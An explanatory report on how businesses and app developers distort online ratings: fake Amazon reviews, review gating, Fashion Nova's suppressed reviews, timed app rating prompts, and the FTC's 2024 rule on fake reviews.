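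Some participants, chosen at random, also received information meant to help them deal with fake reviews. This information cut the harm by 44%. Such a warning can help even though people are bad at spotting products with fake reviews, because it can make them rely less on reviews in general. But the effect might be weaker on the real Amazon, where people may have read the warning weeks earlier, if at all.

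### Amazon's reasons to police reviews

Amazon said that in 2019 it spent over $500 million and employed more than 8,000 people to reduce fraud and abuse. But it also earns a commission when a paid reviewer buys a product, and again when the review persuades someone else to buy it.

Gandhi and colleagues have changed their conclusion about whether Amazon gains overall from fake reviews. In their December 2024 draft, Amazon would have lost a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews and the mistrust they cause. In the 2025 version, fake reviews ultimately harm Amazon. A result that changes direction between drafts probably depends on fine details of the model, so neither answer deserves much weight.

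Both versions find that Amazon has only a limited incentive to remove fake reviews. Shoppers can't see how many it has removed, so if it removes them quietly, the cheating sellers lose sales while shoppers remain as suspicious as before and don't buy more from honest ones. UCLA Anderson Review reports that quiet removal is the worst policy for Amazon's revenue in the short run, and roughly what Amazon does now. The most profitable policy would be to convince the public that enforcement is strict while removing only enough fakes to make that believable.

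This does not show that Amazon deliberately tolerates fakes. It could also be slow to delete reviews because fakes are hard to identify and wrongly deleting honest reviews does harm. He and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Amazon was failing to do enough or weighing short-term profits against its reputation. But the incentives are a good reason not to rely on a platform's own account of how well it removes fakes.

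### Finding buyers through their reviewers

Paid reviewers want their refund, so they try to write reviews that look authentic. Hollenbeck told Nautilus, in *How Can We Spot Fake Product Reviews?*, that this makes fake reviews quite difficult to identify. A seller can ask for any length, tone or number of photos, so a detector that relies on these features may soon stop working.

Sellers have a harder time hiding whom they hired, because they recruit from a limited pool of people, many of whom review one promoted product after another. Two products with bought reviews are therefore more likely to share reviewers than two products without them.

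Shared reviewers can be a strong clue that products bought their reviews from the same group. Suppose two products each get 100 reviews from people picked at random from a group of 16,000. On average, they will share 0.6 reviewers. If the reviewers come from 10 million ordinary customers instead, the average is 0.001. One shared reviewer proves nothing, but a product that shares reviewers with dozens of other products in the same cluster is suspicious.

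Researchers have built classifiers on this idea, using the products from the Facebook groups as known examples. Gandhi and colleagues used one to sort products by whether their sellers had likely bought reviews. UCLA Anderson Review describes a test that was 93% accurate and more efficient than analyzing the reviews themselves. Grouping closely connected products can also work without known examples, which helps because few platforms have research assistants in the groups where sellers recruit.

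An accuracy of 93% would still lead to many false accusations if few products have paid reviews. Suppose that 5% do, and that the test correctly classifies 93% of products with paid reviews and 93% of those without. Only about 41% of the products it flags would then have paid reviews. That may be good enough for choosing which products to investigate, but not for banning sellers automatically. Products without paid reviews can also share reviewers for ordinary reasons, such as being bought by the same hobbyists.

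Sellers could respond by hiring people who have never written a paid review, which would make the network harder to detect but recruiting slower and more expensive. The March 2020 purge suggests that Amazon was already looking at reviewers as well as individual reviews.

### The market since 2020

The most detailed data on the Facebook groups are more than six years old. Even the 2025 version of *Misinformation and Mistrust* relies on the roughly 1,500 products from 2019 and 2020, so its figures do not measure how common bought reviews are on Amazon today.

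The trade has continued, and in 2025 Yelp was still reporting to Facebook and other platforms about groups that traded or sold reviews. Sellers of fake reviews have been subject to civil penalties under a US federal rule since October 2024, but these may be hard to collect from those abroad.

Language models have probably changed this market less than they have changed sites where anyone can post. A paid reviewer on Amazon can now generate the text in seconds, but the seller still has to pay for the product. In the example of the $25 product that costs $15 to make, a review costs the seller about $19.40 whether a person or a model writes it.

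AI may matter more for how shoppers read reviews. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* argues that fake reviews disproportionately influence AI-written review summaries. This is plausible because sellers encourage paid reviewers to write long reviews, which give a summary more material to draw on. The study has to rely partly on proxies for fraud, such as low credibility grades from a review-checking site, so it may partly measure what those grades have in common with the summaries. If the argument is right, a fake review can mislead people who read only the summary, and deleting it months later will not help those who have already bought the product.

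## Review gating and the suppression of bad reviews

A business can mislead shoppers even when every review on its page is sincere, by steering dissatisfied customers away from posting reviews or by not publishing the reviews they write.

### How gating works

Gating starts when a business privately asks a customer a question, such as whether they would recommend it, usually by email or text message after a purchase. Customers who answer favorably get a link to the business's review page on Google or another site, while the rest get a private complaint form. Software can automate this sorting, and some mobile apps ask a similar question before they request a rating.

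Suppose a business has 100 customers, of whom 60 would give it five stars and 40 would give it one. Their mean rating is 3.4. If the business asks all of them for a public review and 20% of each group post one, the page shows 12 five-star and 8 one-star reviews, which also average 3.4. Now suppose the business uses review gating. It sends the public link only to the 60 satisfied customers, and 12 of them post as before. The 40 dissatisfied customers get a private form, but 5% of them find the public page on their own and post there. The page then shows 12 five-star and 2 one-star reviews, which average about 4.4.

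The owner would need to add 36 fake five-star reviews to the original 20 to reach the same average. Gating costs much less, but it leaves the owner with 14 reviews instead of 20, which may make the rating less persuasive.

The size of the gain depends on how many customers are dissatisfied. The table uses the same posting rates as the example, so dissatisfied customers are a quarter as likely to post as satisfied ones.

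| Customers who would give five stars (the rest would give one) | Mean rating of all customers | Displayed mean with gating | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.6 | 4.9 | 0.3 |
| 60% | 3.4 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| 30% | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.3 |

If all three businesses gated, shoppers could still tell which was best, although the differences in ratings would be smaller. If only some gated, the ranking can be wrong. For example, if the worst business in the table gated and the middle one asked every customer for a review, the worst would show 3.5 stars, slightly more than the middle one.

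Gating can also be partial. In *Review gating clarification*, a 2023 post in Google's support forum, a business asked whether its way of collecting reviews counted as gating. It surveyed its clients by chat and sent those who gave a positive score a link to its Google page. It asked the others for private suggestions and then encouraged them to post on Google too, but without a link. The business asked everyone to post but made it harder for unhappy clients, which probably affected who posted. *How Firm Strategies Affect Consumer Biases in Online Reviews*, a study of four ways hotel companies collect reviews, found that the effort of posting influences what the reviews are like.

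The private form is useful because a manager who hears about a problem can fix it. Without it, some owners would be too afraid of public criticism to ever ask for feedback. But a business can offer the private form and still give every customer the public link.

### An industry measurement

The main figures on how much gating raises ratings come from GatherUp, which sells software for requesting reviews and let its clients gate until Google banned the practice in April 2018. GatherUp then switched off gating for all clients. Its *Does Review Gating Impact Star-Ratings?* compares Google reviews of roughly 10,000 business locations in the year before the switch and the year after.

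The average rating fell from 4.66 to 4.59. The number of reviews rose from 32,689 to 53,790, an increase of about 65%, although GatherUp reports 68%. GatherUp concludes that gating had very little effect on ratings and that businesses did better without it.

The fall of 0.07 stars is much smaller than the 0.3 stars in the table for a business whose customers average 4.6. One likely reason is that many people reviewed these businesses without receiving a request, so the gate did not affect them.

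The increase in reviews is harder to explain. If the two averages cover all the reviews in each year, the 21,101 additional reviews must have averaged about 4.5 stars. Most of them therefore came from satisfied customers, whom the gate would have let through. The extra question may previously have put some of these customers off. Google reviews may also have been getting more common everywhere, and GatherUp had no comparison group to test this. It acknowledges that cause and effect are hard to separate in its data.

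GatherUp also had a commercial reason to reassure its clients, a few of whom left when it removed gating. Its figures suggest that gating does little for the ratings of businesses that most customers already like. They don't show how much it helps a bad business, because large changes at a few locations would barely affect an average of 4.6 across thousands.

### Fashion Nova's withheld reviews

In January 2022, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced its first case over a company's efforts to conceal negative reviews. Fashion Nova, an online clothing retailer, used another company's software to manage the reviews on its website. According to the FTC's complaint, the software posted four- and five-star reviews automatically and held lower-rated ones for Fashion Nova's approval. From late 2015 until November 2019, Fashion Nova allegedly approved none of the hundreds of thousands of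 held reviews.

When a website publishes only four- and five-star reviews, no product can show an average below four stars. Suppose that of 100 people who review a dress, 10 give it five stars, 10 give it four and 80 give it one. The true average is 1.7, but the website shows 4.5. A better dress gets 80 five-star, 10 four-star and 10 one-star reviews. Its true average is 4.5, and the website shows 4.9. The gap between the two dresses shrinks from 2.8 stars to 0.4. Shoppers might notice that the worse dress has only 20 reviews, but they would probably assume that fewer people had bought it.

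Fashion Nova agreed to pay $4.2 million to settle the case. The company called the allegations inaccurate and deceptive, according to D'Innocenzio's *FTC fines fashion retailer for suppressing negative reviews*. The FTC described the payment as compensation for harm to consumers, though news reports often called it a fine. Because the case ended in a settlement, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

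The FTC made the order final in March 2022. Fashion Nova must post all customer reviews of the products it currently sells, including those with low ratings. The only exceptions are reviews with obscene, sexually explicit, racist or unlawful content and reviews unrelated to the product or to services such as shipping. Each violation of the order could cost the company up to $46,517.

This case was about suppression after collection, because the dissatisfied customers had already submitted their reviews. Some trade writers described it as a case about gating, as in Near Media's *With $4.2M Fine, FTC Kills 'Review Gating'*, but gating would have discouraged those customers from writing public reviews in the first place. Suppression is also easier to prove, because an investigator can count the reviews a seller withheld but not the ones that gated customers would have written.

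The confusion is understandable, because the FTC addressed gating on the same day. It sent letters to ten companies that offered review-management services, warning them that it is illegal to avoid collecting or publishing negative reviews. Near Media reports that the letter's examples of improper conduct included requesting reviews only from people likely to leave positive ones. The FTC also published guidance for retailers and review platforms. Its 2024 rule on fake reviews later included a separate clause on suppression.

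Fashion Nova's software came from Yotpo, a review platform whose filters let clients sort reviews by stars and sentiment. According to Near Media, the FTC had already investigated whether these filters made it easy for Yotpo's clients to deceive shoppers. The agency did not recommend action against Yotpo, which promised to tell clients clearly that they had to post negative reviews promptly. In January 2021, Yotpo gave clients who used automatic posting 14 days to decide on each withheld review. After that, Yotpo would publish the review itself, so these clients could no longer suppress bad reviews by ignoring them.

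### What Google and Yelp allow

Under Google's current policy, *Prohibited & restricted content*, businesses may not discourage negative reviews or "selectively solicit positive reviews", so they can't choose whom to ask based on how satisfied customers are. They may ask for reviews of genuine experiences if they offer no reward and don't try to influence the rating or the content.

The ban first appeared in April 2018. Local Visibility System (2018), a blog about marketing for local businesses, complained at the time that Google had not explained what counted as selective. The sentence stating the ban disappeared in 2022, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Did Google Remove The Maps Review-Gating Policy?* reported. Google had restored it by October of that year, according to the same site's *Google Review Guidelines Updated* (2022). In April 2026 Google also barred managers from telling staff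 to collect a certain number of reviews or to ask for specific content, such as an employee's name (PPC Land, 2026).

Yelp's rule is much broader. Under its guidelines, businesses "should never ask customers to write reviews". The company's reason, quoted in Practical Ecommerce, is that most owners will ask only their happy customers.

| What the business does | Google | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Asks every customer for a review, without a reward | Allowed | Not allowed |
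| Asks only satisfied customers | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Leaves customers to post on their own | Allowed | Allowed |

Google's rule is hard to enforce because Google cannot see whom a business emailed, and a satisfied customer who receives a review link cannot know that other customers got a private form. PPC Land reports that in 2025 Google published over a billion reviews and blocked or removed more than 292 million that violated its policies. The blocked and removed reviews include every kind of violation, so their number doesn't show how often Google catches gating.

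Yelp can check whether businesses follow its rule by asking reviewers, and Local Visibility System (2026) reported in April that Yelp has begun to do so. Just before reviewers post, Yelp asks them whether the business requested the review, and they can answer "Yes" or "No". They can also skip the question, but Yelp doesn't tell them that. It promises to keep the answers confidential.

The answers could still get the wrong businesses into trouble. Someone may press the wrong button, or a competitor posing as a happy customer may answer "Yes". One reader told Local Visibility System about a restaurant owner who had suggested a review at the end of a friendly conversation. The reader was relieved not to have pressed "Yes", because the request had seemed innocent. It is also unclear what Yelp does with the answers.

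Platforms that catch gating can delete the reviews it produced. Customer Alliance, which sells review software to hotels, says about 250 hotels lost over 100,000 reviews because their software had screened guests for satisfaction before inviting them to post. Customer Alliance competes with that software's maker, so it has an interest in publicizing the story. Deletion is a cruder remedy for gating than for fake reviews, because it removes the opinions of real guests without recovering those of guests who were never invited to post.

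### Asking every customer

Yelp argues that owners ask only happy customers for reviews. This is a good reason to ban selective requests, but it doesn't show that asking every customer distorts a business's rating. Whether it does depends on whether satisfied and dissatisfied customers are equally likely to respond, which can be tested by studying real requests.

Karaman has the best evidence, because the hotel group chose at random which survey takers to invite. Her measure of how well reviewers represent guests is:

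representativeness score = Σ α(s)·ln[α(s) / β(s)]

Here α(s) is the share of all surveyed guests who privately gave the score s, and β(s) is the same share among reviewers. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. It was 0.078 for uninvited reviewers and 0.016 for invited ones.

Invitations did much less to correct the average. In a simulation of a typical hotel, the guests' private mean was 4.41 on a five-star scale. The public mean was 4.51 if the hotel invited everyone and 4.49 if it invited no one. Very satisfied guests were still the most willing to accept. Guests with a perfect private score made up 35% of those the hotels invited and 43% of those who then posted. Shoppers would therefore learn more from invited reviews only if they looked at the whole spread of stars, not just the average.

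These results may not apply to all customers. Only about 2% of guests answered the hotel group's survey, and the analysis covers only members of its loyalty program. The invited guests had also just agreed to one request, which tends to make people more willing to agree to another.

Honest requests might also draw complaints away from more visible sites. Before inviting guests at all its hotels, the group tested the invitations at a random selection of them for one week. Karaman compared 151 of these hotels with 2,140 others and estimated that the trial reduced one-star reviews on TripAdvisor by 48% over 120 days. Such a drop would be worrying, since travelers compare hotels on TripAdvisor, not on a hotel's own website. But most hotels got no one-star reviews there in a period of that length, and the estimate amounts to about 20 fewer reviews across all 151 hotels. The group surveyed around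 ten guests per hotel in a week, which seems far too few to halve the complaints over four months.

*Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* provides a second test, using online retailers that began emailing verified buyers to ask for reviews. It compares the three months before and after the first reviews prompted by these emails with the same months a year earlier. The average rating rose from 3.8 to 4.1, and the number of reviews rose from about 30 to 38 a day.

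Unprompted reviews fell from 30 a day to 19, but they had also fallen over the same months the year before, so the study finds no evidence that the emails replaced them. The estimated drop beyond the seasonal one is roughly 10%, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no drop or one about twice as large. Emailed reviews were also shorter, averaging 160 characters compared with 300.

Yelp cited this research in 2017 as evidence that asking for reviews creates bias, but Search Engine Land's *3 inconsistencies in Yelp’s review solicitation crackdown* pointed out that the study recommends emailing buyers. The researchers leave open which kind of review is more accurate and suggest checking both against expert ratings, such as those from Consumer Reports.

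A study of TripAdvisor is less favorable to asking for reviews. *The Pitfalls of Review Solicitation* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined hotels that started using the site's own tool for requesting reviews. According to HKUST Business Review, the hotels received 34.3% more reviews a month and their average rating rose by 0.151 stars, with the largest increases in ratings at smaller, cheaper and less popular hotels. According to Wang (2026), unprompted reviews fell by 15.5%, and the requested ones were vaguer. If both percentages are relative to the number of reviews before the hotels started using the tool, the hotels lost about one unprompted review for every three they gained by asking.

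However, this study may not show what happens when a business asks every customer for a review. TripAdvisor's tool lets hotels choose which guests to contact, and Karaman cites reporting that some contacted only those they expected to leave positive reviews. Part of the 0.151 stars may therefore come from selective requests, which Google and Yelp forbid.

Askalidis, Kim and Malthouse (2017), in *Understanding and overcoming biases in online review systems*, propose emailing a random sample of buyers to ask for reviews and hiding existing reviews from them while they write. Random selection would prevent gating, and it is practical for a retailer or booking site that has a record of every buyer. Yelp would have to rely on restaurant owners for a list of diners, and an owner could leave out the unhappy ones.

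## Rating prompts timed by apps

App developers can choose when to ask a user for a rating based on what the user is doing, because their software records it. A retailer that emails its buyers for reviews doesn't know what each of them is doing when the email arrives. An app's request usually appears in a small window, called a rating prompt, where the user can tap one to five stars without leaving the app.

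### Apple Podcasts in late 2021

In September 2021, Apple opened its own apps to public ratings on the App Store. A redesign of its Podcasts app that spring had brought syncing problems and other bugs, and by early October the app had 1.8 stars from about 1,000 ratings, according to AppleInsider's *Apple seemingly inflates Podcasts app rating with new review prompt*. On October 25, Apple released iOS 15.1, an iPhone software update, and the app began asking listeners to rate it. In November it had 4.6 stars from over 18,000 ratings. MacRumors' *New Apple Podcasts Rating Prompt Artificially Boosts App Store Score* points out that Apple had made no major changes to the app.

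The App Store shows a simple average, so these figures give the average of the roughly 17,000 new ratings:

(18,000 × 4.6 − 1,000 × 1.8) / 17,000 ≈ 4.76

For an average of about 4.8, at least three-quarters of the new ratings must have been five stars.

An Apple spokesperson told The Verge, a technology news site, that the app had begun prompting listeners "just like most third-party apps" and used the standard prompt that Apple offers to all developers. Apple does not seem to have broken its own rules. The rating kept rising and stood at 4.9 in February 2022, still without an update to the app, according to The Verge's Sean Hollister, quoted in a later addition to the blog post *Reviewing Content Instead of the App* (2021).

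### Why the score rose

One possible cause is that satisfied listeners had not rated the app until Apple asked them to. About 1,000 people had rated it before the prompt, and many of them had probably gone to the App Store to complain. The 1.8 may therefore have been too low. One AppleInsider reader thought that the app deserved three stars at best and that both scores were wrong.

Listeners could also have been confused about what they were rating. Podcast hosts constantly ask listeners to rate their shows in Apple Podcasts, so someone who saw the app's request for a rating could easily think it was about the show. When MacRumors looked, the top review of the app began "Best Podcast Ever!"

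The Birchtree blog post *I Reviewed the Last 100 Apple Podcasts App Reviews and They’re Hilarious* (2021) counted how often reviewers rated a podcast instead of the app. Of the 100 most recent written reviews on November 19, 59 were about the app and gave it two stars on average. The other 41 were about a podcast, and all gave five stars.

Those 100 reviews average 3.2 stars, far below the 4.8 for all new ratings. Most people must have rated without writing a review, and they were much more generous than those who wrote. It is hard to say how many of them mistakenly rated a podcast instead of the app. If 41% of the new ratings were five-star ratings of podcasts, the rest would have to average about 4.6, so most people who rated the app itself must have liked it. If people who rated the app gave it two stars on average, as in the written reviews, more than 90% of the new ratings would have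 to be for podcasts. The true share is probably somewhere in between, since people with complaints have more reason to write.

The timing of the prompt may also have mattered. Someone enjoying a podcast may give the app more stars than they would have just after it lost their place in an episode, even if they know exactly what they are rating. No one can separate this effect from the other two causes using the public figures. 9to5Mac, an Apple news site, adds that some people may have pressed five stars just to close the prompt. It also notes that nobody outside Apple knew whether the prompt went to everyone or only to the app's most devoted users.

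MacRumors found that reviewers of other podcast apps mostly did review the app. Birchtree's wider check gives a more mixed picture.

| App | Recent reviews checked | Share about a show instead of the app |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Podcasts | 100 | 41% |
| The Podcast App | 100 | 31% |
| Spotify | 100 | 4% |
| Overcast, Pocket Casts and Castro | 300 in total | 0% |

People who seek out an app like Overcast presumably know the difference between a podcast and the app that plays it, but many users of Apple's app may never have thought about it. Birchtree doubts that Apple intended the confusion, although Hollister says he told Apple about it and nothing changed.

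A five-star app review from a listener who meant to rate a podcast can mislead a person choosing an app as much as a fake review would. Apple's app, the first result in an App Store search for "podcasts", now appeared there with a high score. These reviews weren't fake, because the listeners sincerely liked what they heard. They weren't an example of selection bias either, since the selection formula assumes that everyone is rating the same thing.

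### Choosing the moment

Apple's *Ratings, reviews, and responses* advises developers to ask for ratings when users are "most likely to feel satisfaction", such as after completing a level or task. Apple's *Requesting App Store reviews* includes sample code that asks only after a person has completed a three-step process at least four times and then paused for a few seconds. Apple calls the number four arbitrary, but says that delaying the request lets people gain experience with the app and give better feedback.

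That is a reasonable argument, but a delayed prompt also misses people who have given up on the app. Suppose half of an app's new users are satisfied, and that after each completed task 2% of the satisfied users and 20% of the dissatisfied ones quit for good. About 94% of the satisfied users but only 51% of the dissatisfied ones will complete a fourth task. If the prompt appears then, 65% of the users who see it are satisfied, even though the developer never asked anyone's opinion.

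Timing can also change the score a person gives. Someone learning Spanish with an app might give it five stars just after finishing a lesson, four on an ordinary evening and two after the app has lost their progress. If those moods account for 30%, 60% and 10% of their time with the app, and they are equally likely to respond in each, requests at random moments would produce an average of 4.1. Requests just after finished lessons would always produce a five, even though the app is the same.

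Unprompted ratings skew low if people leave them because an app crashed. Prompting users after a success may partly correct for these angry complaints, or it may overcorrect.

Some developers try to identify good moments systematically. Lähteenlahti, in *How to hack your app store ratings*, a guide published by RevenueCat, which sells software to app developers, describes a "happiness engine" that awards points for what a user does. In its sample code, opening the app earns 1 point, using a key feature earns 5 and subscribing earns 10. The points then decay:

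score = Σ b·(1/2)^(d/h)

Here b is the number of points an action earned, d is the number of days since the action, and h is the number of days the points take to lose half their value. This half-life is 1 day for opening the app, 2 for using the feature and 14 for subscribing. The app asks for a rating when the score reaches 16, but not within two weeks of the last request.

A person who subscribes, uses the feature once and opens the app on the same day gets 16 points. If they then stop using the app, they have only about 5 points left after two weeks and will not see a prompt, however strong their opinion. The points measure activity rather than happiness, so someone who opens the app and uses a feature three times because it keeps failing also gets 16.

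A cruder method is review gating, in which the guide suggests asking "Are you enjoying [app name]?" and requesting a review only from people who answer yes. Lähteenlahti calls the overall approach ethical because it encourages happy customers to speak publicly and doesn't trick anyone. Although the customers aren't tricked, the resulting score might mislead people who read it, because the app didn't ask unhappy customers for reviews.

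### Apple's and Google's rules

Before 2017, developers could design their own prompts and show them as often as they liked. AppFollow's *How Apple's new guidelines will affect app average rating* describes developers showing the official request only to users who had already said they liked the app. In January 2017, Apple announced a standard prompt that an app could show up to three times a year. Gruber (2017) confirmed with Apple that updating the app would not restart the count. That June, Apple made its prompt compulsory.

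The two main app stores now have the following rules, according to Apple's *RequestReviewAction*, Apple's *App Review Guidelines* and Google's documentation for developers.

| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | At most three prompts in 365 days. After a person has rated the app, another prompt requires a new version and a gap of more than 365 days. | A quota that Google may change. A second request within a month might not appear. |
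| Custom prompts | Apple disallows them. | Developers may not alter or cover Google's rating card. |
| Questions before the prompt | The rules on reviews forbid manipulation but don't mention such questions. | Google tells developers not to ask any, including "Do you like the app?" |
| Timing | The developer chooses, but Apple advises against asking at launch. | The developer chooses, after enough use for helpful feedback. |

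RevenueCat's guide says its approach fits Google's guidelines, but asking users whether they enjoy the app plainly does not. Apple's documentation tells developers not to trigger the rating prompt from a button tap, because the prompt may not appear. This makes it awkward to attach the prompt to a "yes" button but does not clearly ban the question. Neither company can easily stop developers from inferring satisfaction from users' behavior, and Apple recommends asking for ratings when people are satisfied.

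Limits on frequency protect users from nagging, but they also make each prompt more valuable to the developer. A developer who can ask only three times a year has little reason to ask at a random time. AppFollow responded to the 2017 limit by advising developers to choose the time and place wisely, and Google tells developers to "target the best possible moment" because of its quota.

Apple's limit may not always work. One post on its developer forum, *requestReview() prompting repeatedly*, reports that a user saw the prompt about once a day, even after leaving a rating. Another developer described a similar problem, but these reports don't show how common the problem is or what causes it.

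In 2026, Apple began rejecting apps that asked for ratings during onboarding, the introductory screens people see when they first open an app. RevenueCat reports that some apps had collected thousands of five-star ratings this way before users had done anything meaningful. Those ratings can hardly have measured quality. They also make 9to5Mac's suspicion about the Podcasts app more plausible, since people who have barely seen an app may press five stars to get past the prompt.

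InternetUA's *Apple посилює правила App Store* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, presented this as a new rule, but the wording it quotes, a general ban on manipulating reviews, was already in Apple's guidelines in February. RevenueCat describes the change as a new use of the old rule, which seems right. It also speculates that Apple may already have been ignoring ratings left soon after installation.

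RevenueCat advised developers who had relied on onboarding prompts to build a "happiness engine" instead. The new enforcement therefore makes a rating more likely to reflect some experience of the app, though not necessarily a typical one.

### Evidence on timing

Companies that promote rating prompts report large gains. Google's *Babbel increases ratings volume by 64% with In-App Review API* describes how the language-learning company Babbel placed Google's prompt after moments such as a finished lesson "to increase the chance of positive reviews". Its daily average rating was 0.11 stars higher in the 19 days after the change than in the 19 days before, and it received 64% more ratings.

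If the unprompted ratings stayed the same in number and average, the additional ones must have averaged about 0.28 stars higher. An effect of that size is plausible, but the case study is promotional and had no control group. Babbel also introduced the prompt and its timing together, so the figures can't show what the same prompt would have done in the middle of a lesson.

Other claims are even harder to interpret. When Google (2020) launched its prompt, it quoted an employee of the Indonesian shopping company Tokopedia, who said that its five-star ratings had increased fourfold. If lower ratings had also increased fourfold, the average would not have changed. The travel company Traveloka reported its highest rating ever a week after adding the prompt, but did not indicate how much of the rise came from the prompt.

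Controlled evidence on timing comes from shopping rather than apps. In *Ask for Reviews at the Right Time*, Jung, Ryu and colleagues report two field experiments on when to remind customers to review a product. According to *When Is the Best Time to Ask Customers for a Review?*, reminders sent the next day made customers less likely to post a review, while those sent 13 days later made them more likely to. The researchers suggest that people may feel pressured by an early request and resent it, while a later one can refresh a fading memory.

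*Ask for customer reviews at the right time* (2023) reports that the timing of reminders had a negligible effect on ratings. Timing also made little difference to the reviews' length or sentiment, but it did affect how specific they were.

This is a reason not to assume that every change in timing will change scores. But a reminder after a fixed number of days is as likely to reach a customer on a bad day as on a good one, while an app that waits for a finished lesson is designed to avoid the bad days. Babbel's before-and-after figures are no substitute for an experiment on the effect. A developer could run one by prompting a random half of users after a success and the other half at a random moment, then comparing scores and response rates.

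### Ratings that reset with every update

Until 2017, Apple also reset an app's most prominent rating whenever the developer released an update. A sensible reason for this is that an app can change a great deal after people have rated it. If 10,000 old ratings average 4.7 and 1,000 ratings of a much worse new version average 3.0, the plain average of all 11,000 is still about 4.5.

But the reset hurt developers with good ratings, while giving those with bad ratings a fresh start. A developer with 4.7 stars had a reason to leave a small bug alone, because releasing a fix would erase the score and they would have to earn it again. Each update also gave developers a new reason to pester users for ratings.

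In *Platform Design and Innovation Incentives*, Leyden used two years of data on individual apps to measure how updating changed when Apple unexpectedly ended the automatic reset in mid-2017. Updating increased by 35%. The increase was immediate and lasted, according to a summary in Platform Papers, a newsletter about research on digital platforms. Highly rated apps responded most, as did apps that would probably have taken a long time to recover from a reset. This pattern fits the explanation well, since there is no obvious reason for a general rise in updating to be strongest among the developers with the most to lose from a reset.

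Leyden also found suggestive evidence that the old policy had reduced developers' effort. Average quality and the number of new ratings rose after it ended, but these results are less clear-cut because Apple made its standard prompt compulsory at about the same time. Easier prompts could have brought in more and higher ratings even if apps had not improved. They are less likely to explain the increase in updates.

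In most of the other cases, sellers tried to improve their ratings without changing the product. Under Apple's old policy, some developers seem to have protected a good rating by holding back improvements. The rating may have been accurate when they earned it, but it gave them a reason to leave users with an older version.

Apple now lets developers choose whether to reset their rating when they release a new version. It recommends doing so sparingly, because having few ratings may put people off. Written reviews stay online after a reset. The choice removes the penalty for updating, but it also lets developers discard a bad score and keep a good one. A reset is fair to an app that has improved, but Apple's guidance does not make improvement a condition. According to Lähteenlahti, Google Play doesn't allow resets and instead gives more weight to recent ratings. That is probably the better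 compromise, since an update doesn't erase a good score and a bad one fades only if newer ratings are better.

### When a prompt makes a rating more accurate

A prompt is most likely to raise an app's rating when few people rate the app without being asked and most of those who do are angry. Suppose 1,000 people use an app. On an ordinary day, 700 would give it four stars and 300 would give it two, for a mean of 3.4. Without a prompt, 1% of the four-star group and 10% of the two-star group leave a rating. The table shows what happens if the developer adds a prompt and 20% of those who see it respond.

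| Who sees the prompt | Total ratings | Displayed rating |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 37 | 2.4 |
| Everyone, at an ordinary moment | 237 | 3.2 |
| 500 of the satisfied users and 50 of the dissatisfied | 147 | 3.5 |
| The same 550 people, after a success that adds one star to their scores | 147 | 4.2 |

Asking everyone brings the rating much closer to the true rating of 3.4. Asking mostly satisfied users brings it closer still, but only by luck, because their praise happens to offset the excess of complaints. With fewer unprompted complaints, the same prompt would push the rating well above 3.4. When the timing of the prompt also raises the scores users give, the rating ends up almost as far above 3.4 as it was below it before.

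Something similar may have happened to Apple Podcasts, where confusion about what listeners were rating may have added to the error. A prompt that clearly named the app and reached a random sample of listeners would have shown how much of the rise from 1.8 was a genuine correction.

Even a prompt that improves the average can make it harder to notice when an app gets worse. Chen and colleagues, who studied the prompt on Steam, expect this in app stores too, though they have no evidence from app stores. Suppose an app gets 80 positive and 20 negative ratings a week, and a bad update cuts the positive ratings by a quarter. The positive share falls from 80% to 75%. If a prompt had multiplied the positive ratings by five and left the negative ones unchanged, the same update would lower the share only from about 95% to 94%. A developer who investigates whenever the share drops below 78% would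 notice the problem without the prompt but miss it with the prompt. Chen and colleagues expect the effect to be weak where people compare a rating with its own recent history, where the prompt samples users at random, or where most problems lead to more negative ratings rather than fewer positive ones.

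## The 2024 FTC rule on fake reviews and its enforcement

Review sites and app stores can delete ratings and ban sellers, but they can't fine anyone. In the United States, the FTC can ask a court to impose fines under a rule that took effect on October 21, 2024. The maximum civil penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to Benesch's *Five Stars, Zero Tolerance* (2026). That is over 2,700 times the $19.40 that a fake five-star review cost the seller of a $25 product in the earlier Amazon example.

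### Why the FTC wanted a rule

Deceptive reviews were already illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices in general. The FTC had used Section 5 in review cases for years, but it had difficulty making violators pay. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not use the Act's section on injunctions to recover money for consumers.

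The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) describes the slower route that remained. The FTC first had to win an administrative case and order the company to stop. After any appeal, it had to go to federal court and prove that the company had acted fraudulently or dishonestly.

When a business breaks a specific rule, the FTC can go straight to court and ask for compensation for consumers, even if the business didn't know that its conduct was deceptive or prohibited. The FTC can also ask for civil penalties if the business knew, or can fairly be assumed to have known, that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it.

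Refunds alone are a weak deterrent, because a seller who only has to return the profits if caught has little to lose by trying fraud. A penalty can deter more because it can be much larger than the profits.

Companies sometimes paid even without a rule. Fashion Nova settled for $4.2 million, and the FTC (2025) later sent nearly $2.4 million to the company's customers. But a company has less reason to settle if the FTC would need two cases to get any money from it.

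The FTC also had to show that the practices were common, so it cited earlier cases, platforms' statistics and journalists' investigations. In one of its own investigations, it had learned of more than 4,500 merchants that, like Fashion Nova, automatically published only four- and five-star reviews.

### What the rule forbids

The rule, 16 CFR Part 465, counts a star rating as a review even if it has no text. What the FTC must prove about a violator's knowledge depends on the practice.

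| Practice | Who can break the clause | Knowledge the clause requires |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, creating or selling a review that misrepresents who the reviewer is or what they experienced | Businesses | None stated |
| Buying such a review, or getting one from an employee or close relative | Businesses | Knew or should have known that the review was false |
| Offering a reward for a review with a particular sentiment | Businesses | None stated |
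| Reviewing one's own company without disclosing the connection | Officers and managers | None stated |
| Asking employees or close relatives for reviews that then appear without disclosure | Officers and managers | Encouraged them to hide the connection, didn't tell them to disclose it, or should have known about the review and did nothing |
| Passing off a company-controlled review site as independent | Businesses | None stated |
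| Using threats or false accusations to prevent or remove a review | Anyone | For accusations, knew they were false or didn't care |
| Withholding negative reviews while implying that a website shows most or all reviews | Businesses | None stated |
| Selling or buying fake followers, likes or views for commercial purposes | Anyone | Knew or should have known that they were fake |

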